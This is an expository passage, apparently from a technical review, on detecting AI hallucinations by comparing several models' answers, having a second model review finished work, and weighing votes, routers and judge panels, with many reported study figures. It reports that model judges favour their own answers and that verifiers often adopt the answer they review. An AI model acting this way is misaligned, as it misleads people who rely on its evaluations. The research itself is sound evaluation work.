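This result may not hold for more accurate models. If each model accepts only 2% of false claims, independent errors would produce an FA of 0.04%, and nearly all of the actual FA comes from correlation. The same drop in correlation then reduces FA from about 0.75% to 0.55%, which is more than a quarter, compared with a sixth in the first example. Diversity may therefore matter more for today's best models than for those in the study, if accurate models with different errors exist. Goel and colleagues' results suggest that such models may be hard to find.

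Other experiments found more benefit from model diversity. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, found that on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, a model of the same size from another family was as good a verifier as a much stronger model. On TriviaQA, a set of open factual questions, stronger verifiers did better, presumably because they knew facts that the first model didn't. In *FORUM*, three models from different families together outperformed three from one family, even though the single-family models were slightly better individually. Chen also found a benefit from combining different models, but only when they were about equally accurate.

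When a second model catches an error, it can be hard to tell whether this is because the models differ or because one is more accurate. In *Viva La Vida* (2026), AI systems tried to prove an open mathematical result, and models from different companies checked the attempts. In three of twelve cases, a Gemini model approved an attempt that a GPT model rejected. *Viva La Vida* credits the disagreement with blocking these approvals, but the GPT model approved none of the twelve attempts, so it would have blocked them on its own. The result is as good evidence for choosing the more accurate verifier as it is for using models from different companies.

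A buyer can test candidate verifiers on false claims that the first model is known to have made. The share a verifier accepts reflects both its accuracy and its overlap with the first model, so the buyer does not have to choose between accuracy and diversity. With 100 such claims, a measured share of 25% has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the test can distinguish a good verifier from a poor one but not two similar ones.

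## Comparing several models' answers

If two models separately give different answers to a question that has one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. A user can see the difference without knowing the right answer, so disagreement is a useful warning. Agreement is harder to interpret because the models may share a mistake.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. A second model gives a different answer on 70 of those 100, and also on 60 of the 900 that the first model got right. The first model is wrong on 70 of the 130 disagreements (54%) and on 30 of the 870 agreements (3.4%). A person who reviewed every disagreement would check 13% of the answers and catch 70% of the errors. The other 30 errors would not be flagged, and readers might trust them more because two models gave the same answer.

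### Asking one model the same question repeatedly

The simplest method compares one model's answers to the same question asked several times. The answers can differ because models select words partly at random, and they should differ more when the model hasn't learned the relevant fact.

Two methods from 2023 use this idea. SelfCheckGPT, by Manakul, Liusie and Gales, scores a response by how well it matches other responses to the same prompt. Semantic entropy, by Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, first groups the sampled answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. If a share $p_i$ of the samples falls in group $i$, the semantic entropy is

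$$-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i.$$

Ten matching answers give 0, an even split between two answers gives 0.69, and ten different answers give 2.3. A high value suggests a hallucination.

Both methods miss errors that a model repeats every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls an error self-consistent if the model's main answer is wrong and 15 further samples all have the same meaning as that answer. In the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Repeated sampling therefore reveals a smaller share of a larger model's errors.

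Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones, where the model repeats the same wrong answer (guessing gives 0.5). This follows almost directly from the definition, since self-consistent errors have entropy near zero, while some correct answers vary and so have higher entropy. But methods that don't compare samples also did worse on self-consistent errors. For example, the AUROC of probes trained on the model's own activations fell from between 0.86 and 0.96 to between 0.75 and 0.86.

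The same problem affects diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in steps instead of writing it in order. *From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that 13.4% of wrong results were stable across repeated runs. In nearly all of these, all 20 runs gave the same wrong answer.

A second model can help because it often doesn't share the first model's error. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. The multiple-choice studies in the previous section found much more overlap, partly because they counted only questions that both models got wrong. The 9.6% excludes questions on which Llama gave Qwen's wrong answer in only some samples, so asking Llama once would produce the shared error somewhat more often.

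Tan and colleagues also trained a probe on a second model's activations while it read the first model's answer. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers to science questions, adding a probe on Llama-3.1-70B raised the AUROC for detecting self-consistent errors from 0.83 to 0.88. The Llama probe alone scored 0.87, so most of the gain came from using a stronger model rather than from combining the two.

### Rephrasing the question and asking other models

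Some repeated errors depend on how the question is worded. In an example from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SAC3*, a model keeps answering that 3691 is not a prime number, usually because 7 and 13 supposedly divide it. When the question becomes "Is the number 3691 prime?", the model correctly answers yes. SAC3 uses both rephrased questions and a second model:

1. A language model writes ten rephrasings of the question and discards any that don't mean the same thing.
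2. The first model answers the rephrased questions. The second model answers these and the original.
3. A language model compares each new question and answer with the original question and answer. It gives 0 if they mean the same and 1 if they don't. Higher average scores suggest that the original answer is a hallucination.

Step 3 compares question-answer pairs because rephrasing a question can reverse its correct answer. For example, "yes" to "Is 3691 prime?" means the same as "no" to "Does 3691 have factors other than 1 and itself?"

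In tests with GPT-3.5, rephrasing alone raised the AUROC from 66% to 99% on questions about prime numbers, and from 56% to almost 100% on questions about whether a US senator from a given state had attended a given college. These scores are less impressive than they look, because every number in the first set was prime and the right answer to every question in the second was "no". A model with no relevant knowledge could get a perfect score on either set if the rephrased questions happened to make it default to the right answer.

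Results on open questions are more informative. On questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts, the AUROC was 74% for repeated sampling, 81% for rephrasing and 88% for the better of two second models. On a set of questions based on Google searches, rephrasing raised the AUROC from 71% to 77%, and adding a second model did not improve it further.

A second model can even make detection worse. On a version of the senator test in which every answer was a hallucination, rephrasing alone caught 97%, but the full method caught at most 86%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to both second models they tried refusing to answer many of the questions. A system that compares answers therefore needs a rule for refusals. Treating them as missing votes, or sending them to a person, would be safer than counting them as agreement.

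### Checking an answer sentence by sentence

A long answer may contain one false sentence among ten true ones, so a single score for the whole answer is of limited use. Goel, Schwartz and Qi (2025), in *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency*, describe Finch-Zk, an Amazon system that compares individual sentences. It works in four steps:

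1. Several models answer varied versions of the prompt. Some versions rephrase it, and others ask for step-by-step reasoning or break the question into parts.
2. The system splits the original answer into sentences. A judge model compares each sentence with each of the new answers and gives 0 for support, 0.5 for too little information and 1 for a contradiction.
3. A weighted average of these scores determines whether the sentence counts as accurate, neutral or contradicted. One contradicted sentence is enough to label the whole answer as non-factual.
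4. Another model corrects the suspect sentences and then rewrites the answer using the other models' responses.

On FELM, a set of 847 questions and answers with human labels, Finch-Zk caught 53% of the false sentences, and 46% of the sentences it flagged were false. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of those two percentages, was 49%, compared with 47% for SelfCheckGPT.

Using several models in step 1 contributed little to this result. When Claude 4 Sonnet wrote all the new answers, the F1 score for sentences fell by less than a point, although the score for whole answers fell from 65% to 62%. The choice of judge mattered more. In a version where the judge assessed all the sentences at once, switching the judge to Claude 4 Sonnet raised the sentence score from 49% to 56%. Using 20 new answers instead of 5 did not improve the score for whole answers.

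Finch-Zk's corrections raised Claude 4 Sonnet's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, from 71.7% to 75.8%, a net gain of eight questions that could be due to chance. Llama 4 Maverick gained 17 questions with Finch-Zk and 15 with SelfCheckGPT, so the evidence that Finch-Zk's corrections are better than SelfCheckGPT's is weak.

### Using the second model only for uncertain answers

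Running a second model on every question can be expensive. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) first tested whether one model might be enough. They trained a neural network to detect hallucinations from how strongly each of a model's sampled answers implied each of the others, the same information that methods like semantic entropy use. The best existing methods already performed nearly as well as this network, so better formulas for combining one model's answers would add little. Adding a second model's answers improved detection, even when the second model was weaker.

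The method has two stages. In the first, one model gives ten answers, and the method calculates how much they differ on average. If the difference is below a low threshold, the method accepts the original answer. If it is above a higher threshold, the method labels the answer a hallucination. If it falls between the two, a second model also gives ten answers, and the method decides based on how much the two models' answers differ.

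If the first model has $N_t$ parameters, the second has $N_v$, and a share $p$ of questions reaches the second stage, that stage adds roughly $pN_v/N_t$ times the computation of the first. For example, using a 70-billion-parameter model to check every answer from a 7-billion-parameter model adds about ten times the original computation, while checking 40% of the answers adds about four times.

Checking every question with Llama-3-70B as the second model raised the AUROC by 0.07 to 0.10 on average, depending on the dataset. Checking 40% to 49% of questions achieved 70% of that gain, and checking 72% to 87% achieved 95% of it.

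The savings come from accepting consistent answers without a second check, but some of those answers will be the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues describe. That risk might be acceptable for a trivia chatbot. For a drug dose, consistency is a poor reason to skip the second model, because the user has no other warning when the first model repeats a mistake. A hospital with a limited budget could instead send inconsistent answers straight to a person and use the second model on the consistent ones.

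### Measuring a second model's surprise

A second model can also provide a warning without writing an answer. Given any text, a language model assigns a probability to each token based on what comes before it. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana have a second model read the question and the first model's answer, and use these probabilities to measure how surprising it finds the answer. If the answer has $T$ tokens and the second model gives token $t$ a probability of $p_t$, the cross-model surprise is

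$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t\right).$$

An answer of two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02 has a surprise of 10. If both probabilities were 0.5, the surprise would be 2. In one example, Llama-3-8B answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, when the correct year is 1941. Qwen2.5-7B gives "1942" a low probability, which flags the error.

On MMLU, cross-model surprise had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. It rose sharply when only the first model was wrong but much less when both were, so, like comparing answers, it gives little warning of a shared error.

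Gorbett and Jana also tested a related measure, the second model's average uncertainty about each token, along with several alternatives. The table gives average AUROCs for pairs of models whose accuracy differed by more than five points. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems.

| Method | MMLU | TriviaQA, with a passage | TriviaQA, from memory | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second model's surprise | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
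| Second model's uncertainty | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Asking the second model if the answer is correct | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Comparing the two models' answers | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Semantic entropy of the first model | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

Having the second model answer the question and comparing the two answers worked better than both new measures on all four tests, by a wide margin on maths. Measuring surprise takes far less computation, because the second model only has to read an answer, not write one. It is therefore better suited to a first screening of many answers than to a final check on an important one.

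The clearest failure came when Qwen2.5-7B checked Mistral-7B on TriviaQA questions with a passage. The two models' accuracy differed by only one point, and the check's AUROC was 0.42, worse than guessing. Mistral's own uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.85 on the same answers. Gorbett and Jana suggest that Qwen had the same gaps in knowledge as Mistral. Surprise also depends on wording, so a correct answer phrased in an unexpected way can look like an error.

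Closely matched pairs did well on MMLU, so similar accuracy does not always cause this failure. This means a team can't tell from two models' accuracy scores whether the measure will work, and has to test the pair on the kind of question the team works with. All the models in the study have at most 8 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to much larger ones.

### The limit on votes and routers

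A system can also use several models to choose an answer, rather than treating their disagreement as a warning. A vote returns the most common answer. A router picks a model for each question, and a cascade starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one if the first answer seems uncertain. All three methods return an answer that one of the models wrote, which limits how accurate they can be.

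Let $W$ be the event that every model in the group is wrong. Its probability is the all-wrong rate, $\beta$. Whenever $W$ happens, every available answer is wrong, so any method that picks one of them also gives a wrong answer. It can be right only when $W$ does not happen:

$$P(\text{correct})\le 1-P(W)=1-\beta.$$

A perfect chooser would reach this ceiling by picking a right answer whenever there is one. If the best single model has accuracy $a$, no vote, router or cascade can improve on it by more than $1-\beta-a$. This limit does not apply to methods that write a new answer, as Finch-Zk does in its last step.

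Chen measured $\beta$ for groups drawn from 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

| Questions | Models | Best single model | All models wrong | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 67 | 83.6% | 17 of 330 (5.2%) | 94.8% |
| Programming | 18 | 82.5% | 5 of 63 (7.9%) | 92.1% |
| Science, multiple choice | 52 | 84.6% | 0 of 130 | 100% |

The counts are small, so the 95% confidence interval for mathematics is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%. With so few cases, a tester should check each by hand for a faulty answer key.

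The science result reflects the multiple-choice format more than the models' knowledge. If 52 models guessed independently among four options, the chance of them all missing the right one would be about one in three million. Chen asked 79 of the science questions again without the options. All the models then failed on the same 10 questions, so $\beta$ rose from zero to 0.127, and the best model's accuracy fell from 91% to 77%.

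Five language models graded the free-form answers, so mistakes they shared could have affected the count. Some questions may also have become ambiguous without their answer options. Still, a team whose users ask open questions should not estimate $\beta$ from a multiple-choice test.

### Why pairwise correlations don't reveal the all-wrong rate

People often judge a group of models by the average error correlation between pairs, but this doesn't determine $\beta$ for three or more models. Suppose models A, B and C each get two of four questions wrong:

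| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong in case 1 | nobody | A and B | A and C | B and C |
| Wrong in case 2 | A, B and C | A | B | C |

In both cases, each pair of models shares exactly one error and has a correlation of zero, but $\beta$ is 0 in the first case and 25% in the second.

The difference also matters for real models. A standard statistical model used the pairwise correlations on the mathematics questions to predict that all 67 models would fail together on 2.1% of the questions. The actual rate was 2.5 times as high. The predictions were accurate for pairs but got steadily worse for larger groups, which suggests that there are some questions nearly every model gets wrong for a common reason.

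### How much votes and routers gain in practice

Even when a perfect chooser would be far more accurate than the best model, a real system may not be able to match it. On a mix of easier tests, the best of 15 models scored 92.3% and a perfect chooser would have scored 96.7%. Chen trained a router to choose a model for each question, but it achieved 9% of the possible gain, a result indistinguishable from zero. Two more sophisticated routers did worse than always using the best model. When GPT-5-mini acted as the router, with a description of each model's strengths, it chose the best single model every time. A question's wording is apparently little help in predicting which model will get it right when the best ones disagree.

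Simple votes, in which two weak models can outvote a strong one, did worse. Across all 455 possible groups of three models, a majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the group's best member on hard questions and 2 points less accurate on the easier mix.

Voting did help when the models were about equally accurate, with three different models beating three answers from the single best model by an average of 2.7 points. That supports combining models that fail on different questions, but the gain is small for the cost of running three models.

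### Nine judges with the information of two

Evaluators also use votes to grade answers, on the theory that a panel of judges will be more reliable than one. Kohli calculated how much independent information his nine judges provided. If $k$ judges have an average error correlation of $\phi$, the effective number of independent votes is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\phi}.$$

Averaging the errors of $k$ equally correlated judges reduces random variation as much as averaging those of $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent judges. For nine judges with a correlation of 0.391, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. With the same correlation, five judges are equivalent to about 2.0 independent ones, and adding more judges can't raise $n_{\text{eff}}$ above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more correlated and reduced $n_{\text{eff}}$ to 1.9.

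The panel was 72.0% accurate on the main test, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On three other tests, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. A user has to test the judges on labelled items to identify the best member, but they would also need that test to know whether the panel is accurate.

Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than split ones. The panel was wrong on 9.1% of the 319 items on which all nine judges agreed, and on 37% of the others. If the judges had been independent, the error rate on unanimous items would have been about 0.02%. Some verdicts counted as errors may be defensible, because the correct label was the one most of 100 human annotators chose, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed.

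All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but they all gave the same wrong label on only 29. On the other 22, they split between two wrong labels, so a user would have seen a disagreement. The all-wrong rate limits how often a vote can be right, and the rate of unanimous errors determines how often a false answer passes without a warning.

In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models labelled students' mistakes in maths tutoring sessions and agreed with each other more than any of them agreed with the human reference labels. Their majority vote matched those labels no better than the best single model did. These labels depend on interpretation, so the result may partly reflect a consistent reading of the categories that differs from the human one.

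### How often high agreement is wrong

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 graduate students had collected for an assignment. Each student sampled 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, on questions from GPQA Diamond and competition maths. Agreement among the answers only weakly predicted whether the most common one was right, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59.

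The table shows the GPQA results for three setups. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Wrong when agreement was high | Wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% | about 65% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 36% | about 68% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 59% | 28% | about 62% |

GPT-4.1 agreed with itself most often, but its agreement was the least informative. A rule that automatically accepted its high-agreement answers would have accepted nearly as many wrong answers as right ones. Step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4.1 mini's agreement more useful, but it made the errors of Kohli's judges more correlated.

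The error rates come from older models on hard questions, so they don't describe current models in ordinary use. But the table shows that the same level of agreement can correspond to different error rates for different models, so a threshold chosen for one model shouldn't be reused for another.

New prompts did not remove all of the repeated errors. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was wrong with high agreement for every student who tested it, even though the students wrote their own prompts. Only two or three students tested each question on average, so more varied prompts might have exposed some of these errors. Part of the agreement also came from a tendency to choose answers in certain positions, which Ding detected by shuffling the options. In a smaller test, two Claude models and GPT models chose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance.

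### What to measure before relying on agreement

A team can measure how well agreement predicts a correct answer by labelling a sample of its own questions with the right answers and running the models it plans to use on them. Suppose it labels 500 questions and uses three models. The best model answers 450 correctly. All three agree on 400 questions, but give the same wrong answer on 8 of those. On another 12 questions, all three are wrong but their answers differ.

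| Measure | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among unanimous answers | 8 of 400 (2%) | Risk of accepting a unanimous answer |
| Best model's errors that disagreement reveals | 42 of 50 (84%) | Share of errors that a reviewer could catch |
| Correct answers sent for review | 58 of 450 (13%) | Cost of false alarms |
| All models wrong | 20 of 500 (4%) | No vote or router can exceed 96% accuracy |

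The first measure matters most for a high-stakes use, and it needs the largest sample. For 8 errors in a sample of 400, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.9% to 3.9%.

The last measure can show that a router isn't worth building before any money is spent on it. In this example, the best model is 90% accurate, so a perfect router could add at most 6 points, or about 7.5 after allowing for sampling error in the all-wrong rate. If the extra models cost more than that improvement is worth, there is no reason to build the router. Chen recommends doing this calculation with the lower end of a confidence interval for $\beta$.

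Kohli also suggests calculating the effective number of votes, and treating a panel with caution if that number is less than half the number of judges. His estimate became stable at about 200 labelled items. The effective number is a useful sign of redundancy, but it can't replace counting unanimous errors, because panels with the same average correlation can have different numbers of them.

The sample should match the planned use in subject and format. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find the false claims among those that two models both accepted. It had an AUROC of 0.82 on the kinds of claims it was trained on, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new datasets. The team should also use one part of the sample to choose its best model and the rest to measure that model's accuracy.

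After release, a team that reviews only disagreements will miss the errors its models share, so it also needs people to check a random sample of the unanimous answers.

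## A second model reviewing finished work

In a review, the verifier reads the first model's finished text, then accepts it, lists its faults or rewrites it. This lets the verifier check for problems that a separate answer would not reveal, such as contradictions between two paragraphs of a report. Models that answer separately can't influence each other, but in a review the first model's wording, confidence or reasoning may lead the verifier into the same mistake.

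*Trust but Verify* (2026) notes that a verifier can spot an invalid step in an argument without knowing the subject, by checking whether each step follows from the last. Many hallucinations, however, are false facts that the first model confidently states from memory, such as an invented date. These are harder to catch because there is no faulty step to find.

### How the first answer influences the verifier

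Researchers usually judge a review by how much it improves on the first model's answer. In *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, Zhang and Shrestha (2026) also compared the result with how well the stronger of the two models does alone. They tested 48 pairs of open-weight models on maths, knowledge, code and reasoning questions, with each model in a pair reviewing the other's answers.

When Qwen3-8B reviewed Llama-3.1-8B's maths answers, accuracy rose by 33.2 points. But Qwen alone was 39.6 points more accurate than Llama, so the reviewed answers were 6.4 points less accurate than Qwen's own. Only 9 of the 96 combinations tested were more accurate than the stronger model alone.

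The verifiers tended to adopt the answer they were reviewing. When the first model got a question wrong that the verifier had answered correctly alone, the final answer was right only 40% of the time with the stronger model as verifier, and 17% with the weaker one. One question asked how many numbers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors, which means counting the primes up to 31. Llama stopped at 29 and answered 10. Working alone, Qwen correctly answered 11. When Qwen was the verifier, its prompt included a warning that the solution might be wrong. It wrote that the primes go up to 31, but then copied Llama's list and answered 10.

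A simple program that chose between two independent answers was 2.7 to 4.2 points more accurate than review, which also used two model calls. The models tested had at most 72 billion parameters and mostly ran without extended reasoning, so the figures may not hold for frontier models. Still, the result suggests having the verifier answer the key questions before it sees the first model's text. The verifier has to do this in a separate call, because Zhang and Shrestha found that an answer written with the first model's text in the prompt is not independent of that text.

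A model's own accuracy is also a poor guide to how well it reviews. *Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) compared two models that had each answered 803 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions correctly. Both then reviewed a third model's answers, 786 of which were correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 98 errors but changed 122 correct answers to wrong ones, leaving 762 correct. GPT-5.4-mini corrected 93 errors and changed 66 correct answers to wrong ones, leaving 813 correct. A team choosing a verifier should count both the errors it corrects and the errors it introduces.

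Showing the verifier the first model's reasoning can help or hurt. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had several models judge Qwen3-8B's answers to 500 factual questions. Qwen3-8B had answered 23% of the questions correctly. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's figures.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, answer only | Wrong answers accepted, with reasoning | Right answers rejected, answer only | Right answers rejected, with reasoning |
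|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

The weak judge accepted more answers when it was shown the reasoning. The strong judges found faults in the reasoning and became stricter, sometimes too strict, but even they accepted more answers when it came from DeepSeek-V3.1, whose mistakes were probably more plausible. The judges had to give their verdicts without reasoning first, which may have made them easier to sway.

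### Models reviewing their own work

The simplest approach is to have the model that wrote the text check it. Research up to 2024 found that models often failed to improve their reasoning when asked to recheck it without outside feedback, and sometimes made it worse. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) measured how much less often models correct an error in their own output than the same error from an outside source. The average shortfall, or "blind spot", was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%, so the models could often correct their own errors but did not begin to do so without the added word.

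Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, took a false claim, such as "5 × 16 = 96", and changed only where it appeared. They left it in the model's own reasoning or repeated it word for word as a user's message, a tool's output or a stored memory. Llama-3.3-70B never explicitly rejected the false claims in its own maths reasoning, but rejected 87% of them when they appeared as stored memories. Relabelling the claims significantly increased explicit corrections in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, with only 30 trials in each.

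The models often reached the right final answer anyway, without mentioning the false step, so relabelling mostly made errors visible. That is still useful in a review, whose purpose is to report errors, and is a reason to give a model its own work in a fresh session as a document to check.

A fresh session may not remove a model's preference for its own writing. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers to medical questions, including their own. Every judge favoured its own answers, placing them 1.22 positions higher on average than the other judges did. Goel and colleagues found that judges also favour models similar to themselves. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) warns that simple comparisons can confuse such bias with real differences in quality. Comparing different judges' rankings of the same answer, as the medical study did, largely avoids this problem. But a model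 that prefers its own style might still notice a wrong date, so these rankings don't show how many errors it would miss.

### Song's comparison of same-model and cross-model review

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested whether a different model finds more errors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 artifacts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Five errors were then planted in each, 150 in total. One of the five was a factual error, the type closest to hallucination, and the others included contradictions and missing functions.

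Claude reviewed the artifacts under four conditions: in the conversation where it had written them, in a second pass through that conversation, as a sub-agent that also saw the original request, and in a fresh session with only the artifact. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each reviewed them with and without the original request. Each artifact was reviewed three times under each of these ten conditions, for a total of 900 sessions. The table shows eight of the conditions.

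| Verifier | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, with request | 38.4% | 28.6% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4, artifact only | 39.8% | 27.5% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, artifact only | 29.3% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| Claude, fresh session | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Claude, original conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, artifact only | 23.9% | 34.2% | 27.0% |
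| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with request | 20.0% | 35.1% | 24.0% |
| Claude, second pass | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

GPT-5.4's F1 score was not significantly higher than Claude's in a fresh session, though 30 artifacts are too few to rule out a real difference. Claude scored only 1.5 points higher in a fresh session than in its original conversation, which is also not a significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the lightweight model, did no better than Claude in its original conversation. Asking Claude for a second pass was the only condition that scored significantly lower than the fresh session.

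The difference was clearer between pairs of reviews. One fresh Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two fresh Claude reviews found 64 (42.7%). But GPT-5.4's review alone also found 64. On the 29 artifacts where the comparison was possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, which is not a significant difference. The mixed pair may therefore have found more errors than the Claude pair mainly because GPT-5.4 is a better verifier, rather than because it is a different model.

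The 56.7% is also the best result among the available pairings. Claude's three fresh runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the mixed pairs ranged from 44.7% to 56.7% depending on which runs Song combined. Pairs of Claude runs ranged from 30.0% to 42.7%. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third verifier raised the best total only to 58.0%.

The data have other weaknesses. Song is the only author, and nobody checked by hand whether the software matched findings to planted errors correctly. The software compared Korean keywords, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the first fresh run were in English, so it may have undercounted Claude's successes. Song excluded 14 failed sessions. Song also excluded one run of Claude's self-reviews after discovering that most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the files. The remaining Claude records have no raw output to check them against.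 A partial check on another benchmark found no detectable advantage for mixed pairs.

### Newer tests with planted and natural errors

More recent tests also show large differences between verifiers. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. Given a one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Detailed instructions on what to check raised these figures to 61.3%, 53.3% and 37.3%, so a good checklist can make up for much of a weaker verifier's disadvantage.

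Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions. In one case, Litvak deleted a paper's statements that the study was preregistered and that all measures were reported, and no system flagged their absence. Combining systems also means more comments to check. The 11 systems in the results table made about 3,600 comments in total, and Litvak did not measure how many were wrong.

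People miss planted errors too. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) describes an earlier conference experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw. *ProReviewer* (2026) reports detection rates of 15% to 27% for several AI systems on 115 papers, each with one altered finding, result or conclusion. Detection rates depend on how subtle the errors are, so they are not a general measure of a verifier's ability.

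Errors that models make naturally may be harder to catch. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) used 90 code changes written by AI agents. All had passed a benchmark's usual tests, but stricter tests and a later check of the labels showed that 55 were wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 37 of the wrong changes (67%) at low effort, 26 (47%) at medium and 25 (45%) at high. It rejected only 2 of the 35 correct changes at each setting. Smaller Claude models accepted at least 49% of the wrong changes.

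If a sixth of all changes were wrong, having Opus review them at high effort would raise the share of accepted changes that are correct from 83% to 91%. That is a useful improvement, but Opus would still accept almost half of the wrong changes, so its review is not a strong safeguard. Some of those acceptances may have been right, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked.

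### False alarms and their cost

For most sessions, Song's data include counts of findings that matched a planted error (true alarms) and findings that did not (false alarms). The Claude reviews produced 374 true alarms and 1,106 false ones. Reviews by the other models produced 771 true alarms and 1,988 false ones, an average of about 1.5 and 3.8 per review.

A human reader's workload depends on how long each finding takes to check. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) reports that developers took about ten minutes to validate a warning from a conventional bug-finding tool, and about three with a language model's explanation. At those speeds, when another model did the review, a reader would spend 36 minutes checking findings for each planted error it caught, or 11 minutes with explanations. Reading only the findings labelled major or critical would help little,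 because 55% of the false alarms from those reviews had those labels too.

These counts exaggerate the problem because Song counted as false every finding that did not match a planted error, even if it identified a real fault. Zubeldia and colleagues instead assessed the flags that verifiers raised on unaltered papers. Their system, Skepthical, raised 106 flags on 15 astrophysics papers, of which only 2.8% were clearly false. Mathematical flags were much less reliable, with 30% false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning across the frontier systems.

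Farrag (2026) found the same problem in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, which tested six current models on short programs. When asked for a verdict, an explanation and a fix, the models rejected 16.0% of the programs labelled correct. A closer check found that many of those programs were faulty, and with corrected labels the rate fell to 5.9%. The models accepted only 0.8% of the buggy programs.

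When errors are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make a large share of rejections false. With Farrag's corrected rates, about 12% of rejections would be false if 30% of programs were buggy, but 35% if only 10% were. Asking for only a verdict would reduce these to 8% and 25%, but the developer would get no explanation to check.

### What should follow a flag

A flagged claim may still be correct, so it needs checking. If the system applies the verifier's correction automatically, it may replace a true statement with a false one. In Farrag's test, 93% of the fixes for buggy programs passed the tests, but 29% of the edits to programs with no known defect either broke them or did not run.

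The first model's reply is not enough to settle a claim that the second model has flagged. *Trust but Verify* describes a lightweight Gemini verifier that raised challenges but accepted any confident-sounding reply. If two models disagree about a court's decision, someone should read the decision. The author should remove any claim that nobody can settle, or mark it as unconfirmed.

The information shown to a reviewer affects whether they correct the error or defer to the verifier. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people judged whether statements were factual, with various kinds of AI help. Seeing the AI's verdict made people more accurate when it was right but less accurate when it was wrong, so overall accuracy did not improve. Showing only evidence and search results raised accuracy from 61.5% to 79.3% on the items the AI judged correctly, without reducing it on the others. A flag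 should therefore show the disputed sentence and the relevant source passage before the verifier's verdict.

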